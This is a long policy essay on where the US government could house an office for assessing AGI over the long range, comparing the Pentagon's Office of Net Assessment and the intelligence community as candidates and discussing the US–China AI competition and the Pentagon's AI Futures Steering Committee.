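# Where the US government could house a long-range AGI assessment office

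## What the office would do and what it would need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several parts of the US government test AI models or watch foreign AI programs. A long-range AGI assessment office would instead provide ongoing analysis of how AGI could change national power, risks and choices over roughly the next two to twenty years. Its readers would be the president, the cabinet and the officials who plan forces and budgets, all of whom have to commit money before anyone can know whether or when AGI will arrive. Few people have argued publicly about where this work should sit. Most of the relevant material consists of agencies' legal mandates and arguments about related tasks, usually model testing.

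Definitions of AGI differ enough to undermine a plan. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires somebody to deploy the machines. Because those dates are 69 years apart, the office would have to settle on a definition before it published a date.

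Some forecasters now expect AGI at the near end of the two-to-twenty-year range, or sooner. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expected it within one to four years. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published in November by the trade publication Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might come as soon as next year, because AI is speeding up research. If they are right, an office that took three years to staff would open after AGI had arrived. An annual report would probably also be too slow, as Sarma and colleagues warn.

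### Three tasks that look similar

The office would draw on model evaluations, intelligence estimates and technology forecasts, any of which could easily be mistaken for its own product.

| Task | Product | Main readers | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Findings on what one AI system can do and how it can fail | The developer, and agencies that must guard against the system or want to use it | The system in hand |
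| Intelligence estimate | The agencies' agreed judgment on a foreign country or issue | The president, senior policymakers, the congressional intelligence committees | The foreseeable future, now and then decades |
| Technology forecast | Dates or probabilities for a capability | Planners, research funders, investors | Years to decades |
| Long-range AGI assessment | A comparison of how AGI could shift the US position and its rivals' | The president, the cabinet, force and budget planners | Two to twenty years |

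An evaluator who finds that a model can help a novice make a pathogen has an urgent result, but can't tell from that test how far behind the nearest Chinese model is or what the US or Chinese government would do next.

The most formal kind of intelligence estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate. A council under the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) sets the terms, an analyst writes a draft, senior officials from all the agencies go over it, and the agency heads and the DNI then consider the result. Any dissents appear in the text or the footnotes. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 explainer for members of Congress, says that these documents cover foreign developments and "are not net assessments". That limit can matter a good deal. According to intelligence assessments in late 1990, a war against Iraq would last at least six months and cause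 many casualties, and several senators voted against authorizing it largely for that reason. The ground war ended in days. A former committee staffer said afterwards that the senators had never received "blue team" information, meaning facts about US forces, and that nobody had told them about the stealth aircraft. An estimate of China's AI program, however good, would likewise omit information about US capabilities.

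Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast giving some event a 20 percent chance is little help to an official who wants to know whether a given action would change the odds. They would have forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how a particular investment or treaty would affect the timeline, which brings a forecast much closer to an assessment.

The closest established method is net assessment, which compares two or more competitors' strengths, weaknesses and trends to diagnose a competition. *Director of Net Assessment* (2009), a Department of Defense directive, defines it as a comparative analysis of the military, technological, political, economic and other factors "governing the relative military capability of nations". In *Net Assessment*, Bracken (2006) likens the "net" to net profit, because the analyst sets red, the opponent, against blue, the home side, and reports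 the balance. Practitioners use scenarios, war games, trend analysis and plain judgment, because their problems rarely have enough structure for more formal methods. They seldom recommend a strategy. They study long periods because small yearly changes add up. Bracken's example is the number of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan, which rose from almost none to more than 800 in twenty years. AGI assessment would take the same approach but cover more than military power, because economic growth and human control over AI systems are also at stake.

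Congress came close to ordering such an office in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense bill, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee's duties include analyzing the technical paths that could lead to AGI and assessing adversaries' pursuit of it, and its report is due by January 31, 2027. But the named members are senior officials with other jobs, and they only have to meet once a quarter. Congress did not define AGI, and none of the committee's six duties is to compare the US with its adversaries. The mandate expires on December 31, 2027.

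### An early comparison with China

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page memo from January 2025, is an early attempt to compare the United States and China. The think tank wrote it for the incoming president. It compared the two countries' current technology by the number and quality of their language models, private investment, new companies, patents and publications. On national ambition, it contrasted two Beijing institutes that openly aim for AGI with the lack of any named US program. On infrastructure, it weighed American chips, data centers and cloud services against China's 5G networks and electricity, which was about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022, twice the American figure. It concluded that the United States led for now in the performance of its best models and that China was better organized to pursue AGI.

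The memo mentions data management only in a footnote, and talent in little more than a footnote and a passing reference in the text. More importantly, it doesn't cover models that companies have built but not released, how much AI speeds up AI research, or how long a lead lasts. Some of the counts could also mislead. The think tank itself observed that American patents and publications might decline as the big companies grow more secretive. The US score would then fall just as the most advanced work became harder to see.

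Analysts have since disagreed about whether China is aiming for AGI. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers are not, and that they want AI as a general-purpose technology for industry and services. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes China's approach as a messy mix, with AGI rising on Beijing's list of priorities but less central than it is in Silicon Valley.

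A net assessor would have given only a diagnosis, but about half of the 2025 memo is recommendations, including several programs modeled on the Manhattan Project and a small team of technology strategists under the Vice President.

### What a small office might have seen

In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the conservative America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) thinks the government missed a rise in data centers' electricity demand that was predictable by 2022 at the latest. By about 2019, researchers had worked out scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Anyone who extended those trends could see that data centers would need far more electricity. A small office tracking compute trends would have foreseen the energy bottleneck, and the government could have begun clearing regulatory obstacles years earlier.

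Mahmood's example is a good one, but it was easy to find. Mahmood chose it knowing the outcome and does not list trends that looked just as steady and then changed course. The evidence cited for 2022 is published research, so the warning was available, but by Mahmood's account nobody in government had the staff or mandate to pick it up. This is at least as strong an argument for making sure somebody listens to the office as it is for hiring clever analysts.

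Electricity demand rose fairly smoothly, but the about 80 participants at a roundtable in the US Capitol on September 18, 2025, were more worried about changes that might not be smooth. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they thought standard benchmarks were poorly suited to strategic questions. They wanted the government to watch instead for systems that can automate a substantial part of research and development, operate on their own over long periods, or meaningfully shape military or strategic outcomes. They also suggested watching for a rise in bioweapons activity as an early sign that dangerous know-how was spreading.

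These signs have no thresholds, and because the participants spoke under a rule of anonymity, outsiders cannot tell how many held each view. Sarma and colleagues offer more exact signs. They would have planners revise their longer timelines once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects unaided or have substantially automated more than half of AI research. An office could use either sign to decide when to reassess, but not to determine what the change means for the country's position.

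### A sample question

One question brings out what such an office would need to know:

> If a US company automates most of its AI research, how long would its lead over China last, and what would the lead be worth?

Published arguments conflict on whether a lead in AI would last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine". Under this doctrine, once AI research is automated, progress would depend only on how good the best available AI systems are at research. The leader would therefore improve fastest, its lead would grow at an increasing rate, and even a small head start would become insurmountable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that companies cannot prevent a state from stealing their models at current levels of cybersecurity. A rival that stole the weights (the numbers that training produces) would catch up immediately, provided it had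 the skill to use and improve them. A rival that expects to lose may also turn to sabotage.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts growth and leakage into one equation. The follower's capability $F_B$ rises through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of know-how from a leader whose capability is $F$:

$$\dot F_B = \text{own research} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

Here $\delta$ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 11 percent in Gan's scenario. Because diffusion weakens as the gap closes, a follower that starts six months behind, and at first gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted completely. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs 4.4 months. The exercise shows how much a single input can change the answer. The numbers are illustrative, and 12 months does not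 answer the sample question, because a company that has just automated its research has certainly not halted.

At least six inputs matter:

- Unreleased capabilities: what the company's best internal models can do, and how far they are ahead of the ones on sale.
- Computing power on both sides, including how much of it goes to research. Totals alone are a poor guide. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, yet the performance gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.
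- Research speed-up: how much faster the company makes progress because AI does the work.
- Security against theft of weights and methods, and against sabotage.
- Foreign programs: what Chinese developers are attempting and how far behind they are. Kyle Chan put the lag of their top models at several months or more in April 2026.
- Military and economic effects, which decide what the lead is worth.

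Research speed-up may be the hardest of these to measure. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasting experts estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. Their estimate rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, which leaves much room for disagreement even after research automation is well under way. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write that data are thin because most benchmarks cover software engineering and omit the choice of research ideas, and high scores may not carry over to daily work. They propose tracking how a company divides its computing power between uses, how much of its research budget goes to capital, and how its researchers spend their time.

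CNAS lists five ways AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and downstream political effects. None of these is automatic, because a state with AGI would still have to apply it to specific, valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. An office could therefore estimate the length of a country's lead in AGI correctly and still misjudge its value.

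### Four tests and five candidates

Any home for the office has to pass four tests.

- Company data. Can the office find out what a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) has and has not released, and how much of the company's research AI now does?
- Technical staff. Can it hire and keep people who would notice when a company's figures are wrong or beside the point?
- Classification. Can its analysts read secret material on foreign programs and on US plans, and can they still work with experts who hold no security clearance?
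- Influence on policy. Do its findings reach someone able to act on them, and can it deliver unwelcome ones and survive?

Failing one test can spoil otherwise competent work. Bracken describes how RAND analysts in the 1950s overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat. The Bison and Bear bombers had such unreliable engines that few could have reached the United States, but only a handful of people in intelligence knew this, and secrecy rules kept them quiet. The Pentagon officials who read RAND's studies had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

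There are five candidates. The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) is a small Pentagon office dating from 1973, which the Secretary of Defense ordered disestablished in March 2025. The intelligence community is the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other agencies that the DNI coordinates. The DNI also leads the Super Intelligence Force, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that the White House had launched this task force to carry out an accord alongside six frontier developers. The Commerce center is the AI testing center in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. The national laboratories are the Energy Department's 17 research laboratories. Contractors manage most of them, and three of the 17 design or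 engineer nuclear weapons. The fifth candidate is a new body, which could be as small as the strategy team that the Special Competitive Studies Project wanted under the Vice President, or as large as the government-wide hub, modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, that the Federation of American Scientists put forward as an option after its roundtable.

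## The case for the Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) is the only one of the five candidates whose main job has been to make long-range comparisons of the United States with its rivals. Its current condition is also the hardest to establish. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered it disestablished on March 13, 2025, and reportedly brought it back seven months later at a lower rank. Its defenders were worried about China and the future of war. They weren't proposing it as a home for AGI assessment, so anyone making that case has to build it from what they valued in the office.

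### What its defenders valued

In CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), argued for keeping the office. The Pentagon's bureaucracy can block or water down a paper on its way up, so ONA had instructions to send its findings directly to the department's senior leaders. Andrew Marshall, who founded the office in 1973 and ran it until January 2015, told the staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom and said they were there to inform, not to please.

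This would be useful for assessing AGI. If an analyst concluded that AGI would probably make a new class of warship obsolete before the first one entered service, the Navy would have a strong reason to contest the finding. In a paper that needed the Navy's agreement, the finding might end up as only a remark about uncertainty. A National Intelligence Estimate runs a similar risk, although it can record dissents.

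ONA's direct line to the secretary was never entirely secure. Well before the office closed, Defense Daily's *Forbes Concerned OSD Restricting Office Of Net Assessment’s Role* reported that a lawmaker worried the secretary's staff were limiting ONA to stop it from questioning the military's direction.

Krepinevich's best evidence for the value of a long horizon is China. In the 1990s most of Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international order as its economy opened up. ONA's analysts concluded that Chinese leaders wanted the means to overturn that order, which was a good early call. But Krepinevich, who defends the office, chose this example in hindsight, and many of ONA's other studies are secret, so outsiders cannot count the warnings that did not come true.

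ONA usually looked 20 to 30 years ahead, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. That is well beyond when many forecasters now expect AGI. But the office had some practice at shorter horizons. Ashton Carter, the defense secretary in 2015, also wanted assessments of near-term threats, and his choice of Jim Baker, a retired Air Force officer, to succeed Marshall reflected this.

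ONA's strongest qualification may be its practice of comparing the US with its opponents. Unlike the writers of intelligence estimates, ONA could set classified facts about US forces next to classified facts about the opponent's. It also took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to do, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report. Some of that work gave the military nothing tangible or immediate, and the same could easily seem true of an AGI assessment written years before AGI arrives.

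### How the office made an assessment

The Times report calls Marshall's approach "somewhat mysterious", but published accounts make the main steps fairly clear:

1. Frame the question. ONA's original charge was to assess the military competition with the Soviet Union: where it stood, how it was changing, where the United States was ahead or behind, and what problems and opportunities were coming. A good question therefore concerned a competition over time, not one weapon.
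2. Commission studies. The office had only about a dozen staff, so it paid think tanks and other research organizations to look into parts of the question.
3. Run war games. ONA conducted thousands of them, often with the military services or think tanks. In a game, people play each side and have to respond to each other's moves, which can bring out reactions that a table of forces would miss.
4. Write for a very small readership. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, wrote in 2019 that some of Marshall's products went to only one or two people. For the secretary of defense, a paper had to be short enough to read and clear about what the staff did not know.

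ONA could use the same steps to study how long a US company's lead would last after it automated its AI research. It could commission separate studies of Chinese chip supply, electricity and engineering talent. It could then run a game in which the players for Beijing learn of the American breakthrough and choose whether to steal the model, sabotage data centers, start a crash program or offer to negotiate. The secretary would get a few pages on which responses would shorten the lead most and the early signs of each.

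### The B-1 bomber and Air-Sea Battle

The B-1 bomber is the best-documented case of ONA changing a decision. According to the Hudson Institute's version of Krepinevich's essay, the office considered the bomber from Moscow's perspective. The Soviet Union had more than 37,000 miles of border, was obsessed with the threat of air attack and had a separate military service for air defense. It often spent more on air defenses than on its nuclear forces. New American bombers would encourage it to keep doing so, at far greater cost than the United States would pay for the aircraft. The Reagan administration revived the B-1 program in 1981, partly because of this assessment.

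It seems well established that ONA influenced the B-1 decision. It is harder to show that the bomber changed Soviet spending, because by ONA's own account Moscow was already spending heavily on air defense. Still, ONA was clever to ask how the B-1 would affect Moscow's budget, when most people would have asked whether it could get past Soviet defenses. An AGI office could similarly ask how much export controls on chips slow Chinese developers now and how much they push Beijing to build its own chip industry.

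ONA's later work on China caused more argument. The office championed a concept called Air-Sea Battle, in which stealthy US bombers and submarines would knock out China's long-range surveillance radar before a larger naval assault. Opponents warned that strikes on the Chinese mainland could escalate to nuclear war. While US troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, critics also complained that the office too often ignored those wars and studied distant threats that might never appear.

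Events since then have supported ONA's priorities. Air-Sea Battle is a more awkward precedent, because ONA went beyond diagnosis and promoted a way to fight. If an AGI office promoted a policy, such as a government crash program, officials who opposed it would soon stop trusting the office's figures.

### How the office closed

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had criticized ONA for years over its spending and output. The Independent reported that Grassley talked to Hegseth about "ONA waste" in January 2025 and recommended shutting the office. On February 7 he wrote to Hegseth to question whether the office was still necessary. He also asked for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and on its contracts over the previous decade.

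The request about output was potentially more damaging, because an Office of Net Assessment that buys studies but seldom produces a net assessment would be hard to justify. Secrecy makes the charge hard for outsiders to judge. If some papers had only one or two readers, a senator could think a productive office was idle, but an idle office could also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny.

Other complaints were more political. Fox News reported that Republicans had accused ONA of "projects unrelated to its mission". *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts To Famed Russia Collusion* (2025), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, objected to contracts for a man it called a key player in the "Russia collusion hoax", its term for the investigation of ties between Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia.

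In his memo of March 13, Hegseth ordered the department to move ONA's civilian employees to other "mission critical positions", return its military officers to their services and terminate all of its contracts. He also told the deputy secretary to produce a plan within 30 days for rebuilding the office in line with his priorities. Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, reported the same promise from Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman. Parnell did not explain how the new office's mission would differ from the old one's.

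Grassley welcomed the decision and put the saving at more than $20 million a year. That looks too high, because the department kept the staff and planned to rebuild the office. Senator Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, called the closure "shortsighted". Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, pointed out that the department was giving up an office that had helped leaders through the Cold War at a time much like the Cold War. An opinion piece in The Hill, *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake*, called the decision "vendetta-driven".

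The Pentagon soon gave its critics some evidence for this when its Rapid Response account on X accused ONA on March 14 of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the post and concludes that politics was at least part of the reason for the closure. That seems right, because Grassley's questions about output may well have been fair but don't explain the post.

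### What exists now

The 30-day deadline for the rebuilding plan passed in April 2025. In late September, Defense One (2025) cited a New York Times report that still described ONA as shut. On October 24, The Washington Post published an article headlined "Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment". The online encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment*, which cites the article, says the office returned with a smaller budget.

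The Pentagon's historians appear to contradict this. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, 2026), which is current to July 2026, lists Net Assessment in a chapter called "Former and Disestablished Positions". (The department has used "War" as a secondary title since September 2025.) The entry records that Hegseth disestablished both the office and the post of director on March 13, 2025, and does not mention a restoration. The volume's list of current officials, last updated on July 27, includes no director of net assessment. The August edition (Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, 2026) keeps Net Assessment in the same chapter.

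Both accounts can be true, because the volume records senior posts. Its chapter on former positions also includes an assistant to the secretary for privacy and civil liberties, whom Hegseth demoted in October 2025 from principal staff assistant, a rank whose holders advise the secretary directly. The director of net assessment used to hold that rank too. If Hegseth revived the office under someone more junior, the historians could leave the old post in that chapter and omit the new head from the current list. They also warn that the volume is not comprehensive.

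So, as of early December 2026, ONA most likely exists in a smaller form, without the director's post that connected it to the secretary. It's unclear who leads it. Its charter is also unclear, because the 2009 directive gave the duties to the director and no replacement seems to be public.

This is a serious problem for the case, because the direct line was much of what defenders wanted to save. A later secretary could probably restore the post without Congress, since Hegseth abolished it by administrative action. But until then, choosing ONA for AGI assessment would mean rebuilding the office first.

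### The Pentagon's AGI committee

The Pentagon's other AGI assignment is the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Congress ordered in December 2025. It started as a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Congress, 2025). By December, lawmakers had broadened the name in the compromise version of the defense bill (DefenseScoop, 2025).

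The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other named members are:

- the deputies to the heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau
- the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget
- the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer.

The secretary can add representatives from anywhere in the department. Congress did not name the under secretary for policy, even though that official is responsible for defense strategy.

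The committee has six duties, and ONA's method suits some of them much better than others.

| Duty | Fit with ONA's method |
|---|---|
| Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any existing system, up to AGI | Poor: this is policy-making |
| Analyze the technologies that could lead to AGI, including frontier models, new chip designs and infrastructure | Partial: the work needs AI specialists |
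| Assess where adversaries' AI technology, operations and doctrine are heading, including any pursuit of AGI | Good, if ONA can add the US side |
| Analyze how advanced AI would affect the department's operations and future commanders | Good: war games suit this question |
| Write a strategy for adoption, with safeguards, resource needs and measurable goals | Poor: this is policy-making |
| Analyze threats from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to counter them | Partial: ONA could assess the threats and leave the countermeasures to others |

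The April deadline for setting up the committee has passed, but as of early December 2026 the committee does not appear to have announced a meeting or published any findings. It may still be active, since senior officials can meet without announcing it and the report is not due until January 31, 2027. The deputy secretary must then publish the unclassified part, so outsiders should soon be able to judge some of the committee's work.

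Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to give the committee a more specific agenda in a letter to Hegseth, which his office published in March 2026 as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*. Banks asked how large the gap between US and Chinese AI is, and what information would make the estimate more precise. He asked whether AI that does AI research could give one side a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect that China was nearing that point. He also asked about secret Chinese data centers, possible sabotage of American developers, and how Chinese companies' security practices compare with those of US companies.

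These questions come closer to a net assessment than the statute does, because several require a comparison. Banks expected the committee to tell the intelligence agencies which facts to collect for it. He also asked for a staff briefing within 60 days on the department's plans for the committee.

### Whether ONA could staff the committee

Somebody has to do the committee's research between its quarterly meetings, and Congress did not say who. The secretary could assign this work to ONA without a new law. ONA would then have readers who control forces and money, and Banks's letter would give it a list of questions. ONA would also regain some of the access it lost, because the deputy secretary, whom the director of net assessment used to advise, co-chairs the committee.

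But most of the committee's members represent a service or program that AGI might disrupt. If ONA had to clear its drafts with them, it would lose the freedom its defenders valued. It would be safer for ONA to send its own signed paper to the two chairs. The other members could attach objections but not edit it. The committee also expires at the end of 2027, so ONA would need another customer after that.

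The department's AI office is a strong competitor to ONA for this job. Unlike ONA, it has a publicly named head, Cameron Stanley, who sits on the committee by law. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, as it was then called, reported in *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025) that the deputy secretary had put it under the department's research chief, Emil Michael, that August. Michael also sits on the committee, and Breaking Defense reported that Hegseth later reinforced Michael's authority over technology decisions. Michael also works on AI policy outside the Pentagon, as one of the leaders of the White House task force described in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

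Some lawmakers have also looked to the AI office. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have given the office an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study what AGI would mean for national security. In November the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the mission stayed the same, so the new name is not evidence that the office has started work on AGI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

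The AI office would probably win a bureaucratic contest with the present ONA, and it is better placed to write the policy and strategy that Congress wants. But its job is to speed up the use of AI across the department. If it also had to judge whether the department was adopting AI too fast, or whether a rival would gain more from AGI, it would be evaluating its own work. The committee would do better to rely on ONA for those questions, even if ONA is small.

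### A military office and a civilian technology

Fully restoring ONA would not answer the main objection to it, which is that it compares militaries. US companies are building the technology, and AGI would affect wages, economic growth and politics as well as war. The old directive told ONA's director to compare countries' military capabilities and "military potential". "Military potential" could cover economic growth, since a country whose economy grows much faster can eventually pay for a much larger military. But it would be a stretch for it to cover whether people could lose control of AI systems.

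ONA's defenders can reply that the office has always interpreted its mission broadly and used contractors to study economies, populations and new technologies. The B-1 assessment depended as much on Soviet geography and budgets as on aircraft. In 2003 the office commissioned a study of abrupt climate change from two consultants, Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall. If the office could treat climate change as a defense question, it could surely do the same with automated research or a sudden rise in China's growth rate.

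Contractors could provide subject expertise, but they would not give ONA access to information held by AI companies. During the Cold War, most of the facts about the American side were in the Pentagon's own files, whereas for AGI, many of the most important ones are held by a few companies. A contractor could study Chinese electricity supply for ONA, but could not find out what a US company's unreleased model can do unless the company agreed to share that information. Heavy use of contractors would also invite Grassley's complaint again, particularly if the best-qualified ones had AI companies as clients.

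ONA's readership is a further difficulty, because a secretary of defense can change forces and budgets, but the Commerce Department administers export controls on chips, and only the president could decide to offer China an agreement. Krepinevich traces ONA to a 1973 agreement between Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, and James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense. A similar agreement today could send the office's AGI papers to the White House and other departments as well. Without one, ONA would be best suited to the narrower question of how much a lead in AGI would be worth in a military competition with China.

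## The case for the intelligence community

Most of what ONA could learn about Chinese AI beyond the public record would come from the intelligence community (IC), the 18 agencies and offices that the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates. That is one reason to put the AGI office in the IC itself. Nobody seems to have proposed this in any detail, so the case rests on what the agencies already do on other subjects.

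### What the agencies offer

Outside analysts study China's AI program through research papers, company announcements, procurement notices and the models that Chinese developers release. An intelligence agency can also recruit an engineer, intercept a phone call or photograph a building site from orbit. These methods matter most for what Chinese officials and developers would hide, such as a secret data center, a stock of smuggled chips or an order from Beijing to pursue AGI. Kyle Chan and CNAS read the public evidence on Beijing's ambitions differently, and one well-placed source might do more to settle their disagreement than another year of studying speeches. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies have such a source.

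The DNI also influences what intelligence the agencies collect. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026), a critical essay on the DNI's office, lists among the director's powers a framework that matches intelligence collection to the administration's priorities. If an AGI office under the DNI found that its draft depended on a guess about Chinese chip supply, the DNI could tell the agencies to find out. An office in the Pentagon or the Commerce Department would have to submit a request and wait behind others.

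Intelligence reports also have a regular route to the president, whom the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists first among the IC's customers. The DNI is responsible for the President's Daily Brief, a classified summary of the most important intelligence. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced that the staff who prepare the brief would move from the CIA to her office's buildings. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the move would give her more direct control over the brief.

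But a report can have a route to the president and still go unread. In March 2026 The Washington Post revealed an intelligence report concluding that even a large US assault would probably not oust Iran's rulers. Griffin writes in *Estimating the estimators*, an essay on the history of intelligence analysis, that the administration declined to say whether anyone had briefed President Trump on the report before the war began.

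### From request to estimate

The National Intelligence Estimate has a well-established procedure, which an AGI office could borrow:

1. Request. A senior official, a senior military officer or the chair of a congressional committee asks for an estimate, or the National Intelligence Council (NIC) starts one itself. The DNI has to authorize it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*.
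2. Questions. One of the NIC's senior experts, called a National Intelligence Officer, writes a paper setting out the key questions, who will draft what, and the schedule. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* adds that this paper goes around all the agencies for comment.
3. Draft and coordination. Analysts from several agencies usually write the first text, and then every agency reviews it. A CIA description of the process stresses that policymakers take no part, and that any agency may dissent from some or all of the text.
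4. Approval. The final text is the director's estimate. When the director of central intelligence ran this process, before 2005, the other agency chiefs could argue with him but not outvote him.

Analysts also have to state how sure they are. The intelligence directive ICD 203 gives fixed meanings to words for probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Analysts rate their confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence. They could write that a Chinese developer will likely match the best American model within a year, but that they have low confidence in this because it depends on one informant. A president would learn much more from that than from a date alone. Curlee and Feinberg think the directive helped only modestly, mostly by making different agencies' reports easier to compare.

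Readers can also ignore a dissent. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, most agencies judged that Baghdad was rebuilding its nuclear program, partly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence for a revived program unconvincing. The estimate included both objections, which turned out to be right. In an estimate on AGI, the few agencies that employ AI specialists could easily be outnumbered and their dissent ignored.

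The procedure is also slow. The Congressional Research Service warns that coordination can be "quite lengthy", and the models discussed in the first draft could be out of date by the time it ends.

A less obvious problem is that the NIC could not write the American half of a net assessment without help from policymakers. They hold many of the facts it would need, such as the Pentagon's war plans and which chip exports the Commerce Department has licensed. But keeping policymakers out protects analysts who write about foreign countries from officials who have a policy to defend, and bringing them in would weaken that protection.

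### Global Trends and the DNI's net assessment office

Starting in 1997, the NIC published a report called Global Trends every four or five years. Each edition covered the next 15 to 20 years, a much longer period than most estimates cover. The last public edition, in 2021, described five scenarios for the world in 2040. The NIC's Strategic Futures Group was responsible for the reports.

The reports' time horizon would suit AGI, and outside experts could criticize them because they were public. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column on the website QOSHE, former senior intelligence officer Paul Pillar credits earlier editions with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a report that describes many possible futures will get some of them right. The series also surveyed the whole international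 system, while an AGI office would need to make a much narrower comparison and update it far more often.

Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group in August 2025 and rejected its draft of the next report. In its *Fact Sheet* on the cuts, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. ODNI said the draft violated professional standards and conflicted with the president's national security priorities. But former officials told The New York Times that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

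Outsiders can't judge the complaint about standards without seeing the draft. The complaint about priorities is a poor reason to reject a forecast, because a president's priorities don't determine what the world will look like in 2045. An AGI office would face the same danger if it concluded, for example, that the administration's preferred policy was shortening the American lead.

Gabbard made two other changes that would hurt long-range work on AI. She closed the External Research Council, which brought outside experts into the analytic process and which she also accused of partisanship. And she told IARPA, the IC's research agency, to fund work on near-term problems rather than long-term concepts that might never matter to the agencies.

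The DNI once had a net assessment office too. In 2019, when the office was new, its director, Dan Flynn, told Breaking Defense that it would study what foreign intelligence services were doing, which technologies would be most effective, and how the strategic environment was changing. It would then recommend to the DNI how the US agencies should respond. Flynn had come from the Strategic Futures Group. Most of the staff would come from the agencies, with outside experts as needed, and the office was unlikely to publish its results.

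Despite its name, this office is a limited precedent. Flynn said all of its work was for "internal decision making", so the DNI would have used it to decide on the IC's own funding, training and research. An AGI office would have to advise the president on the whole country's position. Flynn's office does show that the DNI can set up a unit to compare American and foreign capabilities, at least when the American capabilities are those of the DNI's own agencies. Its later history is unclear, and ODNI's 2025 fact sheet doesn't mention it.

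### What survives

ODNI had about 2,000 employees in January 2025 and about 1,300 when Gabbard left in June 2026. It then lost more staff under Bill Pulte, a housing regulator whom Trump made acting director. By late July, the office was little more than half its original size, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026).

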